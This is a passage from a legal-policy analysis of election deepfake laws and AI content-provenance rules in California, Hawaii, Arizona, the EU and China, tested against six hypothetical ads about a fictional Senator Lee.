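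The same video can thus be lawful on one account and criminal on another. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents both plaintiffs, objected that the word "parody" was in the title and not in the video, and that the statute has no exception for labels outside the video. That is a fair reading of the text, but the court's reading gives satirists an easy way to protect themselves, which the California and Hawaii courts did not think they had.

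The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with one that X Corp. brought in 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In X's case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled on December 2, 2025, that the company lacked standing to argue that Section 230 overrides the ban, FindLaw reports. She did not rule on the First Amendment claim. X has amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general has asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the company still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If a court rules on the First Amendment claim, Eighth Circuit precedent will include *281 Care Committee*, which struck down Minnesota's earlier law on campaign lies.

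A pending case in New Mexico may show whether a test of dishonesty works better than a test of harm. The state's law makes it an offense to spread deceptive media within 90 days of an election if the distributor knows it misrepresents someone and intends to mislead voters. The law separately requires a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads. The Babylon Bee sued on August 11, 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

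### Defamation

The narrower rules that the courts recommended already exist, and the simplest is defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is usually very hard, because critics can say they made an honest mistake. It is much easier with a deepfake that invents a quote, because whoever made it knew the quote was fake. The Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that altering a person's words can meet this standard if it materially changes their meaning.

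Defamation law has no date window and applies regardless of the sponsor or the software used, but it is slow. Driehaus brought his own defamation claim over the abortion accusation and lost in 2015, more than four years after he lost his seat. Even a win would have come too late to help him in that election.

### Lies about how to vote

Courts have been most willing to allow bans on false information about voting itself. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Claims of this kind are easy to check, and false ones, such as a wrong election date, contribute nothing to political debate.

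A law limited to false statements about the time, place and means of voting might not have covered the best-known AI case. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The call did not give a false date or polling place, but it misled people about the consequences of voting in the primary.

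New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. Jurors don't give reasons, but both arguments were about whether the case fit the formal categories "election" and "candidate" in a law aimed at deception.

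The Federal Communications Commission had more success, fining Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. The phone company that transmitted them paid $1 million to settle. The fine was based on a caller ID rule that applies regardless of what a call is about or how the caller made the recording.

The prosecution of Douglass Mackey also failed for a reason unrelated to free speech. In 2016 he posted images on Twitter that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A federal jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts. The conspiracy law does not cover a person who posts the same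 images alone, even if many voters believe them.

### Impersonation and Arizona's alternative

In 2024 the FEC said that its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to any technology, but this did not change whom the ban covers. The main provision applies only to federal candidates and people who work for them. It forbids them to pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Ad A might qualify, since Lee's opponent attributes words to her that she didn't say. But the campaign could answer that it had signed the ad and never pretended to act for her. The provision doesn't apply to ad B because the sponsor is an independent nonprofit. A rule about deception can therefore be avoided the way donors avoided campaign finance rules in the 1990s, by using another speaker.

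Arizona chose a milder remedy in 2024. Its House Bill 2394 lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a digital impersonation is not really the candidate. The candidate generally gets only that declaration, not damages or an order to take the recording down. A publisher who made clear that the recording was fake has a defense.

This is probably the easiest of these rules to defend, because a declaration adds an authoritative correction without silencing anyone. It is also a form of the counterspeech that the California and Hawaii courts preferred. The declaration's value depends on how fast a judge rules and whether the people who saw the fake hear about the ruling. A separate Arizona law requires labels on deepfakes of candidates near an election.

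### The six test ads

Suppose Lee is a state senator in Hawaii, Act 191 is still enforceable, and none of the ads carries a notice. The defamation column assumes that the invented quote is one that would disgrace her, such as an insult to her voters.

| Ad | Defamation | Hawaii's Act 191 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the opponent's campaign airs the fake, ending "Vote against Lee" | Covered | Covered |
| B: a nonprofit airs it, ending "Call Senator Lee" | Covered | Probably covered |
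| C: the nonprofit airs it 100 days before the vote | Covered | Probably covered |
| D: an unpaid supporter posts it and the campaign reposts it | Supporter covered, campaign probably shielded | Supporter probably covered, campaign possibly shielded |
| E: a satirist's exaggerated version | Not covered if nobody could take it as fact | Depends on how believable it is |
| F: the campaign splices genuine recordings | Covered | Covered, as "digital technology" |

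Defamation law and Act 191 treat ads A, B, C and F almost alike, which no rule based on wording, dates or sponsors has done. Changing the last line, the month or the editing software gains the sponsor nothing under defamation law and very little under Act 191. The nonprofit behind ad B could argue that "Call Senator Lee" doesn't oppose her election, but the Hawaii court's reading of "advertisement" makes that argument weak.

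Ad D is still a problem. Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them, so a campaign that reposts a stranger's video is probably not liable for defamation, even if it knows the quote is fake. Section 230 may also limit state laws such as Act 191. It would not protect a campaign that had helped to make the video.

The sponsor could also avoid defamation law by inventing a quote that loses Lee votes without damaging her reputation in the legal sense. Attributing an unpopular policy to a politician does not usually do that kind of damage. If the invented quote is a promise to close rural hospitals, Lee may lose thousands of votes and still have no case. Act 191 would have covered this case because the quote could change how people vote.

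## Rules that label synthetic media whatever its subject

A provenance rule requires synthetic media to carry a mark of its origin whatever its subject. It would cover the fake video of Senator Lee promising to close rural hospitals, which defamation law probably would not. Nobody would have to decide whether the quote harms Lee or whether the ad concerns an election.

Most of the old workarounds fail when a rule labels all synthetic media. A fake that ends "Call Senator Lee" needs the same label as one that ends "Vote against Lee", and so does an AI picture of a cat. A sponsor can't avoid the label by airing the fake earlier or passing it to a nonprofit, and would have to change the tool used to make it.

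### Who has the duty, and what viewers see

A legislature can put the duty to label on the company that makes the AI system, the platform that distributes the content, or the person who publishes it. A sponsor that has to label its own ad will consider how many votes the label might lose it. A company that sells an image generator to millions of people has little stake in any one race and little reason to help a customer hide the origin of a video. But the company loses control of the file once the customer downloads it.

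The mark can be a visible or audible label, or it can be embedded in the file's metadata or in the image or sound itself, where only software can read it. An embedded mark doesn't spoil a joke or take up screen space, but voters learn nothing from it unless software detects it and displays the result.

California legislators argued over visible labels in 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes State Senator Josh Becker as saying that such labels lead people to assume unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that a visible label is still the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. Both points seem right, and the legislature sided with Becker.

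### California's AI Transparency Act

The Act (SB 942) passed in 2024 and took effect on August 2, 2026. At first it applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers had to embed a mark and offer users an optional visible label. Eight weeks later SB 1000 removed the size threshold and the optional label, with immediate effect.

According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California must now embed a mark in the images, audio and video the system creates or alters, as far as technically feasible. The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove and must include the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The company must also provide a free tool that checks files for the mark, or direct users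 to someone else's.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also known as AB 853, set later deadlines for other businesses. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces another law that revised the platforms' duties.

| Who | Duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI systems | Embed a mark and offer a free checking tool | August 2, 2026 (smaller systems from September 30) |
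| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect marks, show users what they reveal, and not knowingly strip them | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add marks | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Mark genuine recordings by default on new devices | January 1, 2028 |

A campaign that airs a fake has no duty under this Act, though it may have one under the state's election laws. The Act's definition of a platform covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines, but not television or radio stations. So a fake video of Lee could carry a perfect embedded mark, and someone who saw it as a television ad would not know the mark was there.

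The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI developer.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that make AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers, the people and organizations that use the systems, must tell the public when they publish a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

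Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the marking duty for providers. That duty started on December 2, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission had proposed February 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the delay covered only systems already on the market before August 2 and did not cover the duty to disclose deep fakes.

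Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and detecting AI content. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the chairs of the group that drafted that part of the code as saying its rules were aligned with California's, but they said this before SB 1000 dropped the visible option. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a big developer has much more reason to comply in Europe than in California.

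### China's labeling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on September 1. AI services must add metadata to the files they generate and a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, such as a synthetic face or voice. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers that a post is AI-generated if they find it, or that it may be if the only evidence is the user's declaration or the platform's own detection.

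The Measures forbid anyone from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding a label. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also mentions a ban on deleting digital watermarks, but in AB 2713 that ban applies to large platforms, not to the person who made the file.

A Chinese service may supply a file without the visible label if a user asks. The user must then label it, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. These requirements make the rule harder to get around, but the records also give the authorities a list of people who wanted unlabeled content. California instead barred companies from collecting more personal information than they need to comply.

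### Hawaii's consent law

After federal courts struck down their election deepfake laws, California and Hawaii turned to approaches that don't single out elections, Axios reported. Press summaries describe Hawaii's Act 247, signed on July 14, 2026, as a ban on deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. The act covers fewer ads than that description suggests, and it doesn't require synthetic media to carry a mark, so it isn't a provenance rule.

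The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes it unlawful to knowingly publish a realistic AI imitation of an identifiable person without written consent if the imitation is published in connection with an advertisement, causes harm, or is used for fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime. The person depicted can sue for damages and for an order to take the imitation down.

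Act 191, which the court struck down, defined an "advertisement" as a message for or against a candidate or ballot question. Act 247 defines it as a message whose primary purpose is to promote a product, service or commercial transaction, which excludes campaign ads. A campaign ad could still count as an imitation that causes harm, but the Act exempts parody, satire, criticism and "political or educational expression". The campaign behind ad A would claim that exemption and would probably succeed.

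Hawaii has replaced one category with another, which reverses the incentive. In 1996 Citizens for Reform kept electoral words out of its ads to escape the rules. Under Act 247, a company that wants to sell gold coins with a fake Senator Lee has a reason to add political content to its ad. A judge would probably recognize a crude attempt at evasion, because the test is the ad's primary purpose, but the formal categories in campaign finance law were meant to avoid that kind of question.

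The Act takes account of the ruling against its predecessor by covering only imitations that cause harm, not those that risk it, and by letting only the person depicted, that person's estate or the attorney general sue. A separate Hawaii law from the same month, described in Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law*, requires a disclosure when an ad uses an AI-made person who isn't identifiable as anyone real, so it would not cover a fake of Lee.

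### The categories that remain

A provenance rule has no "political" category, but it still has to define its subject, and each definition leaves something out.

The most obvious of these limits was size, which SB 1000 removed for AI developers. California's law still covers only publicly accessible systems, so a consultant who makes ads with a private system is arguably outside it, at least if the consultant built the system. If the consultant licensed the system and changed it to stop adding marks, the supplier must end the license or demand a fix once it learns of the change, but it doesn't have to monitor its customers. Developers abroad are formally covered if Californians can use their systems, but a county lawyer in California will find it hard to collect a penalty from them.

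The rules must also separate AI content from ordinary editing. SB 1000 excludes listed "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to color. The EU exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the material. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the Commission's guidelines describe these exemptions in much more detail than Article 50 does, so an exemption that seems to apply may turn out to be narrower. A fixed list like California's is easier to follow, but cropping can change what a picture appears to show. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the state's exclusion.

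In Europe, if a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the publisher only has to disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. California's original law exempted television, streaming, film and video games, but SB 1000 narrowed the exemption to video games (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

Assistive technology is a harder case. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech. A mark on a candidate's synthetic voice could make her own words look fake and disclose her disability. Becker worried that a permanent exemption would let dishonest users avoid the rule, so the law exempts assistive systems only until 2029 and fines companies $50,000 for falsely claiming to make them.

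No provenance rule covers deception done without AI, by splicing or impersonation. How much a sponsor gives up by switching to these methods, *e* in the cost model, depends on the lie. Splicing can fairly easily reverse the meaning of a real sentence, but it can't easily produce a minute of Lee speaking to the camera about hospitals she has never mentioned. No one has reported a sponsor choosing a tool to avoid a mark, though California's Act had been in force for only three months by the midterms.

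### How often a mark reaches the viewer

An embedded mark helps a voter only if the AI tool adds it, it survives copying and sharing, the platform reads it, and the voter notices the resulting label. If each of these four steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, voters would notice a label on only 41 percent of fakes.

Audits from 2025 suggest that the early steps worked much less often than that. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators. About 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18 percent visibly labeled deep fakes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 pieces of AI content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled about 30 percent of them. The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to eight platforms. The video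 carried Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, but only YouTube told users it wasn't real.

These audits measured mostly voluntary practice, before the California and EU duties applied. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit since, and the platforms' duties in California don't begin until January 2027. The results may improve a good deal. But the auditors used ordinary tools and didn't try to hide anything, while a sponsor who wants to deceive can look for the tool or channel with the weakest marking.

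People can also add an AI mark to authentic footage, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. If somebody did this to a real recording of Lee insulting her voters, she could point to the mark and deny having said it.

### When most content has some AI in it

A label for all AI content will mean less as more people use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 political ads, and 40 of them are deceptive AI fakes. If 100 ads use AI and all of them are labeled, 40 percent of the labeled ads are fakes. If 800 use it, perhaps to clean up the sound or generate a handshake, the share falls to 5 percent, and voters would soon learn to ignore the label.

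If every fake had a label, voters could still be reassured by an unlabeled ad. But if platforms label only 30 percent of AI content, as in Indicator's audit, voters can learn almost nothing from a label about whether an ad is fake. Suppose 800 of 1,000 ads use AI and 40 of those are fakes. Then 240 ads have labels, and 12 of them, or 5 percent, are fakes. Of the 760 ads without labels, 28 are fakes, or almost 4 percent.

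The EU requires machine-readable marks on all synthetic media but visible labels only on deep fakes. That should keep the visible label meaningful, but someone must judge whether a video would falsely seem authentic, as under most state election laws. California instead relies on a more informative mark, which distinguishes content that AI created from content that AI altered. The mark doesn't have to reveal what changed, so an altered background would get the same description as an altered sentence. The committee's analysis describes the state's larger plan as labeling AI content "fake", labeling much real content "real", and displaying both labels. If cameras mark most genuine recordings by the 2030s, voters may find the "real" label more useful than the "fake" one.

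### The First Amendment and marks on AI systems

Defenders of these marks will probably rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could discipline him for the omission, because advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts about what they sell. A state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to satisfy than exacting scrutiny.

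An embedded mark fits that description fairly well, because it identifies a product, its version and the date, much as a serial number does. In 2014 a federal appeals court used *Zauderer* to uphold another rule about origin, which required labels telling shoppers the countries where a meat animal was born, raised and slaughtered.

The main objection to applying *Zauderer* is that the lawyer in that case was advertising his own services, while an AI company's mark appears in someone else's speech. If a campaign makes an ad with the system, the mark becomes part of a political message, which is not commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to the reports that California required from X because it did not regard them as commercial speech. In *NIFLA* the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a notice that clinics had to give about services the state offered and they did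 not.

The reports from X would have disclosed the company's opinions on contested subjects, though, whereas a date and version number are facts. The campaign also loses little, because its ad looks and sounds the same. A visible label on the same ad would be harder to defend, for the reasons that apply to AI labels in election law. Dropping the visible option therefore made California's law easier to defend in court but less useful to voters.

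Provenance rules also avoid most of the trouble that *Reed* caused for laws that sort speech by subject. They require the same mark on an AI cat picture, an attack on Lee, and a flattering fake of the kind Montana's law mostly left out. Courts may still apply a strict standard, because they often treat any compelled statement as a rule about content. The rules are also open to the objection that they cover an enormous amount of harmless material to reach a few deceptive fakes, which would matter a great deal under strict scrutiny and much less under *Zauderer*.

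These marks could also weaken anonymity. California's mark names the AI company, not the user, and the checking tool can't reveal personal information without the user's consent. But the unique identifier and time in the mark might let a company with account records work out who made a file, and a court could order it to do so. Someone in Margaret McIntyre's position who made an anonymous leaflet with AI would have less protection than she had.

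The duties on platforms seem more open to legal challenge than those on developers. A platform that must show users what a mark reveals is being made to comment on other people's posts, and it might also invoke Section 230, which defeated California's AB 2655. The state could answer that the platform only passes on data already in the file and is not liable for what the post says.

No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to California's AI Transparency Act. The closest case is one the AI company xAI filed in December 2025 against a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued, among other things, that the law compels speech. The companies best placed to challenge the AI Transparency Act may not want to. The committee recorded no opposition to SB 1000, and the industry group TechNet, which supported the bill on condition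 of further amendments, praised it for favoring embedded marks over visible labels.

### Ads B, D and F

The table assumes that the makers of ads B and D used a popular AI system that complies with the law, and that the marks survive. The California column also assumes that the platform duties of January 2027 are in force.

| Ad | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: a nonprofit airs the AI video on television, ending "Call Senator Lee" | Embedded mark, but nobody has to tell viewers | Embedded mark, and the nonprofit must disclose the fake | Embedded mark and a visible label from the AI service |
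| D: an unpaid supporter posts it and the campaign reposts it | Embedded mark, which a large platform must show for both posts | Embedded mark, but probably no duty to disclose it | Supporter must declare it, and the platform must label it |
| F: the campaign splices genuine recordings without AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last line of ad B and the nonprofit's status have no effect in any column. In California, though, what voters learn depends on the medium, because the same video would come with a notice on a large social media site. A sponsor could avoid the notice by buying television time instead, which many sponsors want to do anyway.

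California's approach works best for ad D, which election and campaign finance rules handled badly. Under the AI Transparency Act, the supporter has no duty. The AI company marks the video and the platform displays the information, no matter who posts it.

The EU does worse because its visible label depends on who publishes the video, and only a "deployer" of the AI system has to add one. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so it probably excludes an unpaid supporter. The campaign didn't use the AI system, so reposting the video probably doesn't make it a deployer either. Like a California campaign under AB 2355, a European party could wait for its supporters to make fakes and repost the best ones without a label.

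Ad F escapes all three rules, but California's camera rule may help a little from 2028. A platform could show that the genuine recordings of Lee came from a particular camera, and the spliced version might have no such record. But for years most genuine footage will have no record either, because the rule applies only to new devices and lets owners turn the mark off.
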